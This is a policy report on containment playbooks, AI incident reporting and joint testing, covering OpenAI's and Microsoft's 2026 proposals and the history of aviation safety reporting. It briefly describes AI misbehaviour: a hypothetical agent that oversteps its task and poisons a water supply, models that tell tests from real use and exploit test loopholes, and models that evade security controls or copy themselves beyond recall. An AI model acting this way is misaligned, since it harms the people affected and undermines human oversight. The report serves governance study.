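# Containment playbooks, incident reporting and joint testing for frontier AI models: the proposals and the evidence

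## What containment, incident reporting and joint testing mean

Containment playbooks, incident reporting and joint testing are three tools for governing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A containment playbook is a plan, written before anything goes wrong, for limiting, stopping or isolating a dangerous model. It specifies who acts and what triggers action. In incident reporting, someone who knows of a failure reports it to a body that can learn from it or act on it. In joint testing, several companies or government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, evaluate the same model using an agreed method. All three have older counterparts in aviation, medicine and computer security. OpenAI proposed them together in an April 2026 policy paper.

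### Weights and the off switch

A developer's options for dealing with a dangerous model depend mostly on who holds its weights. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access to AI models. At the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next three, people can use it through an app, send it requests from their own programs, or fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes), but the developer keeps the weights. From the fifth level on, anyone can download the weights. The last two levels add the code and training data, first with restrictions on use and then without. GPT-5 and Claude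 4 were hosted models, while DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 were open-weight.

Switching off a hosted model is technically simple because every request goes to servers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can refuse one customer, disable one feature, restore an older version or refuse all customers. These changes are called deployment corrections. They don't undo harm that has already happened, and they disrupt customers who depend on the model, which is one reason a company might hesitate to make them.

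The developer of an open-weight model cannot control access to it in this way. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews an existing set of safety procedures to identify those that assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release, since those fail once the weights are out. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models itself, so it is hard to dismiss as a rival's complaint. It notes, however, that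 the largest open models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and modify, which concentrates the danger among well-resourced actors.

Open models are also close behind the best closed ones. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at only several months. A dangerous ability that first appears in a model that can be switched off may therefore appear fairly soon in one that can't.

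Theft of a hosted model's weights would have the same effect immediately, because the thief could run the model beyond the developer's control. The stolen model would probably be more capable than any openly released one. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft, but Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. A developer's ability to contain a hosted model therefore depends on how well it secures the weights.

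### Hazard, near-miss, incident

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent, a model that can take actions through software, to read the sensors at a treatment works and write a daily summary. Whoever set up the agent's account also gave it permission to change the chlorine dose. Although nothing has happened yet, the permission is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm.

In March the agent raises the dose far above the limit while clearing a warning message. This is a near-miss, because an engineer coming on shift notices the figure and corrects it before any water leaves the works. In June the agent does the same thing on a holiday weekend, when nobody is at the desk, and the error becomes an incident when people in several hundred households drink the water and fall ill.

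The agent did the same thing both times, and only the engineer's timing differed. The basic reason to collect near-misses is that they can expose the same fault as an accident without the harm, and there are many more of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety events caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

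Definitions differ, however, on whether the March event was an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, reserves "incident" for events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes near-misses as hazards. Wei and Heim count both near-misses and harmful events as incidents, and they split the earlier stage in two. They call the faulty permission a hazard while the agent is in a test environment and a "situation" once somebody connects the agent to the live works. A broader usage defines an incident as an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a control, and a near-miss as an event that could have become an incident but did not. Under that usage, the March event would be an incident if the company had expressly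 forbidden the agent to touch the dosing. US guidance on "control incidents", California's law on "critical safety incidents" and the EU's law on "serious incidents" each use different criteria.

Incidents are also hard to count. If forty water companies have copied the same faulty set-up, that could count as one incident or forty. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list this as an open question in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

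### Who reports, to whom, and who gets to see it

Reporting can be mandatory or voluntary. Wei and Heim compared nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that mandatory reports mostly cover severe harm and mostly go to a regulator, which may then impose penalties. Voluntary schemes collect reports of near-misses and faults that have not yet hurt anyone. Under this division, the water company would have to report what happened in June but could choose whether to report what happened in March.

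Secrecy in incident reporting involves two separate choices. The first is who knows the reporter's name: everyone (an open scheme), only the body that receives the report (confidential), or nobody (anonymous). The second is whether to publish the report's contents. An agency that knows the name can publish the report without it or publish nothing. Wei and Heim identify fear of exposure and reprisal as a primary reason individuals don't report, but anonymity makes it hard for investigators to ask follow-up questions. Some schemes instead offer a safe harbour, a rule that shields people who report from some penalties or stops an authority from using the report against them.

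Reporting schemes also differ in who receives the reports. A regulator can force changes, but it may avoid seeking out reports that make its own record look bad. An agency without powers to punish tends to be trusted more but can compel less. Companies can also report to each other, since each is best placed to check its own models for the same fault. Members of the public mostly go to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. If AI users behave the same way, governments will learn of most problems users notice only when companies pass them on.

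Wei and Heim suggest separate schemes for learning and accountability, arguing that one scheme can rarely serve both because people do not volunteer information that could get them fined. Other publications are more hopeful about combining elements of both. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours mandatory reports from developers alongside voluntary reports from users, and cites as a precedent the web portal of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which accepts both kinds. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to EU aviation law, which obliges people to report, protects them when they do and requires the removal of identifying details. The two positions are closer than they look, because it is largely the penalty that deters people from reporting, and a legislature can require reports without penalising people for what they disclose.

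### Sharing, reporting and responding

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, a later OECD paper (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), lists 29 items that a report might contain under mandatory or voluntary schemes. It explicitly leaves out what anyone should do afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) covers those next steps. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its brief separates three activities that people often treat as one.

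| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
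| Who | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

If the agent's developer warns its competitors in February that its model tends to use permissions it does not need, that is sharing. The formal notice to an authority in June is reporting. Response, which includes the containment playbook, means cutting off the agent, flushing the pipes and warning the households.

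On the last two, the Frontier Model Forum points out that a duty to report does not by itself give anyone the capacity to act. An authority can receive the June notice within the hour and still have nobody on duty who knows what to ask the developer for. Its brief therefore recommends building response staff and protocols alongside any reporting duty, and advises companies to write playbooks, test how they escalate problems and get to know outside partners in advance.

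The Forum's position on near-misses is more open to dispute. It would leave them to voluntary channels, arguing that broad duties bury serious reports under trivial ones and that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal obligation. Dixon and Frase, in work for Georgetown University that Sidhu and colleagues discuss, want mandatory reporting of all incidents and near-misses. Wider duties mean more work for everyone, but the extra reports can reveal harms that look negligible one at a time. Which approach is better depends largely on whether companies would volunteer their near-misses. The Forum's members also have an obvious interest in the narrower duty.

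In March 2025 the Forum's members signed their own agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The brief reports "concrete safety and security improvements" in the first year but describes none of them and gives no numbers. The pilot covers only the six companies named above, so neither the water company nor its regulator would receive information through it.

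### How each tool could feed the others

Developers can use test results to decide what to monitor. If three institutes test the agent's model and all find that it sometimes exceeds its instructions, the developer can monitor for that behaviour, and the playbook can require staff to suspend the agent's permissions, call the customer and preserve the logs when the monitor raises an alarm. Incident reports then show what the tests and the playbook missed. For example, the testers may never have tried a model with control of physical equipment, or the playbook may have relied on a phone number that nobody answers at weekends.

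Incident reports would still be needed even if testing improved. Bengio and colleagues found that models have more often been able to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it used to be. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), reporting limits further harm, exposes weak controls and informs repairs, but does not prevent a hazard from arising. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for explicit routines that turn reports from the field into new evaluations, policies and instructions for operators. Without these routines, a regulator could receive a confidential report while testers keep using tests that don't take it into account.

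This cycle mostly fails for open-weight models, because the developer sees little of how people use the model and cannot withdraw it. Developers therefore have to rely far more on testing before release. That testing also has to cover what the model could do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm, and it remains unclear how to estimate that worst case rigorously, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

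### What would count as evidence

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most measures for absorbing and recovering from AI harms work, including incident response protocols. So it helps to decide in advance what would count as good evidence.

The weakest evidence for a containment playbook is that the document exists. An exercise is stronger evidence, particularly if the staff do not know the scenario beforehand and someone publishes what went wrong. Use in a real incident is stronger still, provided there is a record of when people noticed the problem, when they acted, what they cut off and what kept running. For joint testing, the useful evidence is whether a second team found something the first had missed, whether the developer changed anything as a result, and whether later incidents involved behaviour that the tests had covered.

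Reporting schemes have a longer record. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries and checks whether each has an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and coverage of near-misses. It checks separately for published records of reports that officials received or handled. These records matter most, since a channel can exist for years without anybody using it. When the US rail industry copied a well-regarded aviation scheme, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined.

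The best evidence that a reporting rule works is a change in harm. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. Complaints are an imperfect measure of thefts, but they track harm much more closely than the number of reports filed.

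Those running a reporting scheme should also be able to estimate how many incidents it misses. One researcher estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Few such figures exist for AI. Sidhu and colleagues cite one from a study of cloud services that run generative AI, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

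Without such figures, a rising number of reports means very little. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count mixes at least three things: how much people use the systems, how often use leads to harm, and how much of the harm people report. In an invented example, people use an agent for 1 million hours in the first year, one hour in 10,000 ends in an incident, and people report half of the incidents, which gives 50 reports. In the second year, use grows to 4 million hours, the rate falls to one in 20,000, and people report three-quarters of the incidents, which gives 150 reports. The number of reports has tripled even though the rate of incidents per hour has halved.

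In real databases, the number of entries can be far lower than the number of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched one for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, representing two cases. The twelve entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few described whole populations of users rather than single events. Their method ranks direct measurement above combinations of partial sources, and ranks expert judgement last. They give no figure when the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, and they stress that an absence of data does not indicate an absence of harm.

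## OpenAI's April 2026 proposal and the responses to it

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First* on 6 April 2026. The 13-page paper contains 20 ideas. Eleven concern the economy, including a public wealth fund and a shift in taxation from labour to capital. The other nine concern safety and accountability, including containment playbooks, incident reporting, joint testing, audits of the most capable models and limits on how governments use AI.

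*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's web page announcing the paper, called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offered research grants of up to $100,000 to people building on them. OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by 9 June. It would be unfair to fault such a document for not being a draft law, but some of its gaps matter more than others because they determine whether a government or a company would be in charge in an emergency.

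### The three ideas

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a newsletter sent out with the paper, summarizes the containment playbooks idea as developing "coordinated response plans to limit harm from dangerous or uncontrolled AI systems". In the paper itself, the playbooks are for systems already released, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026). An AI-generated critique that shares the paper's title, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), quotes the instruction as "develop and test", so OpenAI also wants the plans tested. OpenAI accepts that some systems may be impossible to recall because they act autonomously and copy themselves, according to YLH's *Policy Analysis*, a critique on a small personal website. The playbooks are therefore meant to cover cases that a developer cannot resolve by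 refusing requests at its own servers.

OpenAI wants an incident-reporting system through which companies tell authorities about "AI failures, misuse, and near-misses". This is broad enough to cover the water company's near-miss in March. Five weeks later the Frontier Model Forum, to which OpenAI belongs, recommended leaving near-misses to voluntary channels. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI's system is voluntary, but that isn't clear from its summary.

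The third idea is a global system of AI institutes that would share information about risks, "coordinate evaluations, and respond to crises". Coordination is looser than joint testing, because institutes could divide the models among themselves, and then no second team would check the first team's work. The crisis role connects the institutes to the playbooks, since people in one country can run a model released by a company in another.

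*Welcome to the Machine* (Crews, 2026) recounts that OpenAI compared these efforts to the systems people built to manage the risks that electricity, cars and aviation brought along with their benefits. The comparison is loose enough to support almost any kind of rule. The commentary *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* makes it more specific. It likens the playbooks, incident reports and monitoring after release to practice in aviation and critical infrastructure, on the grounds that OpenAI no longer treats safety as something to solve before release.

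The summaries leave most of the hard choices open.

| | What OpenAI specifies | What its summary leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Containment playbooks | Coordinated plans for limiting harm from dangerous or uncontrolled systems | Who declares a system dangerous, who can order a company to act, who pays for exercises, whether anyone publishes the results |
| Incident reporting | Companies tell authorities about failures, misuse and near-misses | Which authority, how soon, whether reporting is compulsory, whether a report can lead to a penalty, what the public sees |
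| Network of institutes | Institutes share information on risks, coordinate evaluations and respond to crises | Who convenes and funds them, whether developers must provide their models, whether the institutes publish their findings |

The proposal drew an early complaint about who pays. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, argues that OpenAI makes companies responsible for testing before release and then hands the risk to the public. Salvaggio also recalls that OpenAI promised its internal safety group, the "superalignment" team, 20% of the company's computing power and gave it 1–2%. If OpenAI asks a government to fund safety work, the government could reasonably ask for a firm commitment in return. Funding also affects whether a playbook works, since one with no budget for exercises will probably go untested.

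### What OpenAI added later in 2026

In a policy agenda dated 3 June, OpenAI (2026) listed playbooks, incident reporting and international bodies among "more ambitious ideas" that policymakers should begin considering. It also backed state legislation in California, New York and Illinois that includes public reporting on safety incidents. It's unclear why OpenAI listed incident reporting among the more ambitious ideas when it already supported legislation that includes it, unless it had a broader system in mind for later.

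The company's *Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, also from June, was much closer to a legislative proposal. According to the blogger thezvi's summary, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, it would build a national framework on the state measures, with rules on independent audits, whistleblowers and the detection and reporting of critical safety incidents. The summary also lists liability for developers with no blanket safe harbours, which would allow narrower protection for companies that report but doesn't guarantee it.

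The blueprint's main proposal is a mandatory evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the blueprint by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, notes that CAISI could not block a release and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. The blueprint also relies on private assessors, most of whom do not exist yet. The think tank suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover.

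The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI had specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds and measurement methods. OpenAI's agenda makes the override conditional on having "a comprehensive federal framework in place". But if Congress passed the framework and left the thresholds for later, developers could be freed from state duties before the federal ones required much of them.

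OpenAI made its fullest statement on reporting on 9 September, about two months after the July incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting site Hugging Face. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety rules and a specific duty to notify. A developer would have to send prompt written notice to the affected parties if its model, during development or evaluation, gets around another organisation's security controls without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information.

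This fills several of the gaps in the April proposal, since it specifies a trigger, a sender and a recipient. But it is narrow, and would not cover the water company's agent even in June, when people fell ill, because the agent was already in commercial use and had permission to change the dose. Lehane also supported federal reporting of "other serious AI incidents", but OpenAI was still working out which ones. OpenAI was also developing its own framework for reporting consequential cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues a goal in ways that violate what people intended.

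Lehane wanted internationally compatible standards for measuring capabilities and for deciding when development should slow or stop. That is more ambitious than coordinating evaluations, though Lehane did not mention a network of institutes. Lehane did not mention containment playbooks either, and the nearest item is "greater national preparedness". The omission is odd because Lehane also predicted that open models would increasingly approach today's frontier and become broadly available, which is one of the best arguments for having a playbook.

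### Did OpenAI oppose the same duties in California?

Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* urged readers to take the April paper seriously but stay wary of the company's self-interest. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that critics saw the paper as a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

Salvaggio's article gives the most concrete version of that suspicion. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that included incident reporting, third-party audits, pre-deployment safety protocols and whistleblower protections. OpenAI opposed the bill and, Salvaggio writes, lobbied Newsom for the veto. Less than two years later, the company was proposing incident reporting and audits as new ideas.

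The charge of inconsistency is fair on those two measures. Salvaggio suggests, sympathetically, that OpenAI may have objected to a state regulating frontier models, or to the bill's details, rather than to its aims. OpenAI's later conduct makes it less convincing that the company objected to state regulation on principle. By September it had supported frontier safety legislation in three states, and Lehane endorsed four more California bills, including one to designate independent organisations that assess AI risks and one to set standards for AI auditors. OpenAI still preferred federal rules but was willing to accept state ones in the meantime.

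Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. The statement doesn't mention SB 1047, but it is a real reply. Its timing gives it some weight, because the four bills had passed the legislature and were on their way to Newsom, the same stage at which OpenAI had asked him to veto SB 1047. The company seems to have changed its position, although it might treat a bill that let an official halt one of its releases differently.

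### Who could order a model contained?

YLH focuses on the playbooks. OpenAI proposes that companies and governments coordinate, but does not propose a government authority that could act without a company's cooperation. This makes OpenAI "a necessary partner" in containing a danger it may have helped create. YLH calls this regulatory capture written into the emergency plan.

Part of this dependence is practical and no law can remove it. The developer of a hosted model knows how the service works and controls access to it, so a government that wanted to shut off one dangerous feature without cutting off every customer would need the developer's engineers. But a law can change whether the developer is free to refuse, and here YLH has identified the most important gap in the proposal.

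The objection is weaker for open-weight models, since their developers have no special power over the copies. Containment depends more on hosting sites, cloud companies and whoever is running the model, so OpenAI would not be indispensable. A playbook written mainly by developers could easily leave those groups out.

OpenAI's later papers only partly answer YLH. The blueprint would let CAISI examine models before release but not block their release. Lehane promises that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot make safe, and wants governments to set common standards for when that should happen. Neither proposal would allow an official to order a company to withdraw a model already on the market.

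### The free-market objection

Crews, a regulatory scholar at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, shares YLH's worry about capture. But while YLH wants public authority over the companies, Crews thinks the partnership between government and large companies is itself the danger, and would bar the federal government from building a network of AI institutes.

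Crews argues that such partnerships favour a few dominant firms, while smaller ones struggle with compliance and reporting. This is plausible. Lehane replies that frontier safety requirements would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" and that startups would be exempt. That would relieve startups of the compliance burden, but the large laboratories would still have a lot of influence over how officials understand the risks, because they would supply the models, much of the expertise and most of the incident reports. Lehane argues that public standards would reduce these companies' power, because at present they largely set their own rules. That depends on whether the public body has enough skilled staff to disagree with them, and Crews doubts that federal agencies reliably have the expertise.

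Crews also rejects OpenAI's historical comparison, arguing that regulators kept communications, aviation and electricity artificially separate and made them brittle. As an example of brittleness, Crews cites the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which shut down a major fuel line on the US East Coast. But Crews does not show that regulation caused the pipeline's weakness, and a fair judgement of aviation rules would have to consider accidents as well as lost wealth.

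Crews proposes private insurance, contracts and competition as an alternative. Insurance could help, since an insurer might refuse to cover a water company whose agent can change the chlorine dose. But insurers need to know how often things go wrong, and incident reporting is one of the few ways to find out. Contracts are also limited, because the water company has one with the agent's developer but the households that drank the water don't. Those households could sue afterwards, but a lawsuit would not help much during the holiday weekend, when someone needed to turn the agent off.

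### Microsoft's framework

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft published its own proposal, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (Microsoft, 2026), citing "loss-of-control incidents" over the previous six months. The company's president introduced it in a blog post, also titled *AI safety can't wait* (Smith, 2026), warning that technology was outpacing society's ability to keep the public safe. The proposal is aimed largely at Congress. *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) lists its five main steps, one of which includes responding to AI incidents.

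OpenAI's April summary put failures, misuse and near-misses into one system. Microsoft would have governments separate three activities:

- mandatory reporting of defined critical incidents
- operational collaboration to contain and repair them
- protected sharing of vulnerabilities, near-misses and warning signals

The water company would have to report the June poisoning if the definition covered it, and could share the March near-miss under protection. This division closely follows the one that the Frontier Model Forum, of which Microsoft is also a member, recommended in May. It should encourage organizations to share more near-misses than a single channel would, but how many more depends on what "protected" means, which the executive summary does not define.

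Microsoft is also more specific about what should be in place before an emergency. Governments would coordinate the intake of reports, set up secure channels and response protocols shared with industry, plan for continuity and recovery, run exercises for severe incidents and plan how to learn from them. High-consequence systems would have a "safety brake", a tested control outside the AI system that can pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity. A brake could work for the water company's agent, but not for a downloaded model whose user has not installed one.

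Microsoft answers YLH's question about authority more directly than OpenAI's papers do. It wants government testing before release to be mandatory for the most advanced models. It also wants legislation that creates, in advance, the authority to impose graduated measures, starting with demands for information and more testing. Where necessary, these could go as far as limits on access to computing power or "stronger public control". The executive summary does not specify which official would decide, how quickly, or what right of appeal there would be.

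For severe incidents that cross borders, Microsoft proposes compatible incident categories, common information fields, national points of contact, secure notification channels and cross-border exercises. If an American company's agent malfunctioned at waterworks in Spain and Chile on the same day, officials could see from the common fields that the two reports described the same fault, and with named contacts they would know whom to call in Washington. Countries could adopt these modest measures without first agreeing on how to regulate AI.

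The framework would also have the institutes do more together than "coordinate evaluations", as OpenAI proposes. Governments would agree on test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, run joint testing exercises, and accept each other's assessments where the requirements and methods are equivalent. Mutual acceptance would spare developers from repeating the same test in every country. But it could also remove the second check that makes joint testing valuable, if each institute relied on whichever one tested first.

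Microsoft drew the same suspicion as OpenAI. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accuses the company of double standards and of trying to make it harder for smaller rivals to catch up. Microsoft's framework, however, has chapters on what the company itself is doing, including one on incident response. Even without a new law, Microsoft could run a containment exercise on its own systems and publish what went wrong.

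## How aviation reports and investigates, and what its record shows

Several proposals for AI incident reporting borrow from aviation, where the United States splits the work among three agencies. NASA collects voluntary reports of mistakes and near-misses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules, penalises people who break them and runs air traffic control. NASA and the NTSB can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so they have to persuade the FAA, the airlines and the airports to act.

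NASA's role dates from the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain on 1 December 1974 while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

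The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, with FAA funding.

### What NASA does with a report

Anyone can file a report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. Airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026, and controllers filed 266.

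The form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. Below it are questions about the aircraft, weather and location, and a space for the reporter to describe what happened. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the next steps:

1. Two analysts read the report within five working days and look for urgent hazards. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
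2. They combine reports of the same event, and may phone the reporter to clarify something.
3. They remove names, companies and other identifying details, then return the strip to the reporter as a receipt.
4. They add the most useful reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

The scheme is therefore confidential while an analyst might still have questions, and anonymous afterwards. The FAA says nobody has breached that confidentiality under NASA's management. The drawback is that NASA doesn't verify the reports, as its *ASRS Database Online* warns, and once the identifying strip is gone, nobody else can trace the reporter to check them.

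Reports of accidents and crimes are exceptions, and NASA passes them on with the names still attached. It sends accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA.

### What the immunity covers

ASRS gives reporters fairly narrow protection, though people often describe it as immunity. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to seek reports from NASA or use them to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also promises to waive the penalty for some violations that it discovers by other means.

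Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and a controller sees it on radar. The FAA can use the radar data to open a case and formally find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot lacks the necessary qualifications or competence.
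- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is proof that the pilot filed a report. This design is clever because it gives pilots a selfish reason to report quickly whenever someone else may have noticed their mistake. Some people therefore file mainly to protect themselves, though their reports can be just as useful. Controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

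Companies worry about publicity as well as penalties. In October 2026 the FAA finalised an order that generally exempts safety information from freedom-of-information requests if organisations volunteer it through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* that the exemption does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct, and that the FAA can still publish aggregated data or findings with identifying details removed.

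### From a pilot's report to a correction

A pilot at Los Angeles International Airport reported that a concrete area beside runway 25L looked like a taxiway but led nowhere. A crew that turned onto it by mistake could have left the runway. *ASRS Reporting*, a presentation by Koteskey, an adviser to the ASRS director, describes what happened from the pilot's report to the airport's response.

An analyst summarised the hazard, and on 19 January 2023 NASA sent the airport manager a "For Your Information" notice, the less urgent of its two kinds of written alert. The airport replied that it could not remove the concrete because it was part of a tunnel. It had already painted the area green with a yellow X, and the markings met the standards. But it accepted that crews might not see them clearly in bad weather and promised to enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway.

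Another notice that year concerned a procedure rather than a marking. The FAA found that one of the pilots' charts and the controllers' chart gave different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait for clearance to continue. A controller might therefore have expected an aircraft to turn the other way. The FAA alerted the Chicago control centre and expected the charts to be corrected by 5 October 2023. The controllers' reporting programme has changed procedures too. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, credits one report with a new route between two busy airports in the Northeast. Pilots can easily program the route into their flight computers, which reduces radio calls.

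In each case, someone with the power to fix the problem chose to do so. The airport could have answered that its markings met the standards and left them unchanged. NASA and others picked out these cases as successes, so the cases don't show how often people ignore an alert.

### Investigating accidents without assigning blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for accident investigation. Under these rules, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents and incidents. SKYbrary's *Introduction to Accident Investigation* (2023) quotes the annex: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Courts and regulators can still do so separately.

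The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The country where the manufacturer assembled the aircraft can take part, and a country whose citizens died can send an expert to visit the scene and see the factual information, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a chart from the airlines' trade association, shows that investigators issue a preliminary report of the facts within 30 days and a public final report within 12 months. If they need longer, they publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident.

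The NTSB does this work in the United States. Congress made it completely independent of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, in 1974. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* explains that this independence lets the board criticise the department without a conflict of interest. The law also keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages, as SKYbrary's *National Transportation Safety Board (USA) (NTSB)* notes, so companies have less reason to fear that a report will cost them money in court.

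The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates some 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, and another 500 accidents in other kinds of transport. It manages this by bringing in outside organisations as "parties", according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. The FAA is always a party by law, and the board chooses the others for their expertise, so an airline or manufacturer may help investigate its own accident. SKYbrary's *Parties to the Investigation* explains that the parties take part directly only in gathering facts and can't send lawyers. The board reaches its own conclusions about the cause.

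The NTSB then makes recommendations, which nobody has to follow. In 2021 it recommended that certain air-tour operators carry equipment to receive and display the positions of nearby aircraft. In November 2024 the FAA replied that it would not pursue additional requirements for this kind of technology. But after 67 people died beside a helicopter route near Washington, the NTSB made an urgent recommendation on 11 March 2025 to restrict part of the route, and the FAA took that part off its charts within three days.

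### How much of aviation's safety comes from reporting?

Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, researchers at MIT, estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a roughly 39-fold improvement.

Reporting to ASRS grew over much of the same period, from about 400 reports a month at first to usually more than 10,000 now. By April 2026 it had collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA also credits it with contributing to better teamwork training for crews, the rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, and the development of collision-avoidance equipment.

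It is hard to say how many lives incident reporting has saved, and NASA itself acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* credits technology, operating practices, regulation and a professional workforce for aviation's safety. Reporting influences all four, so its effect can't simply be separated from theirs. US airlines offer no good comparison group either, because they all gained access to ASRS at once. Researchers could compare countries, since Britain started a similar scheme in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997, but much else about flying changed in those years.

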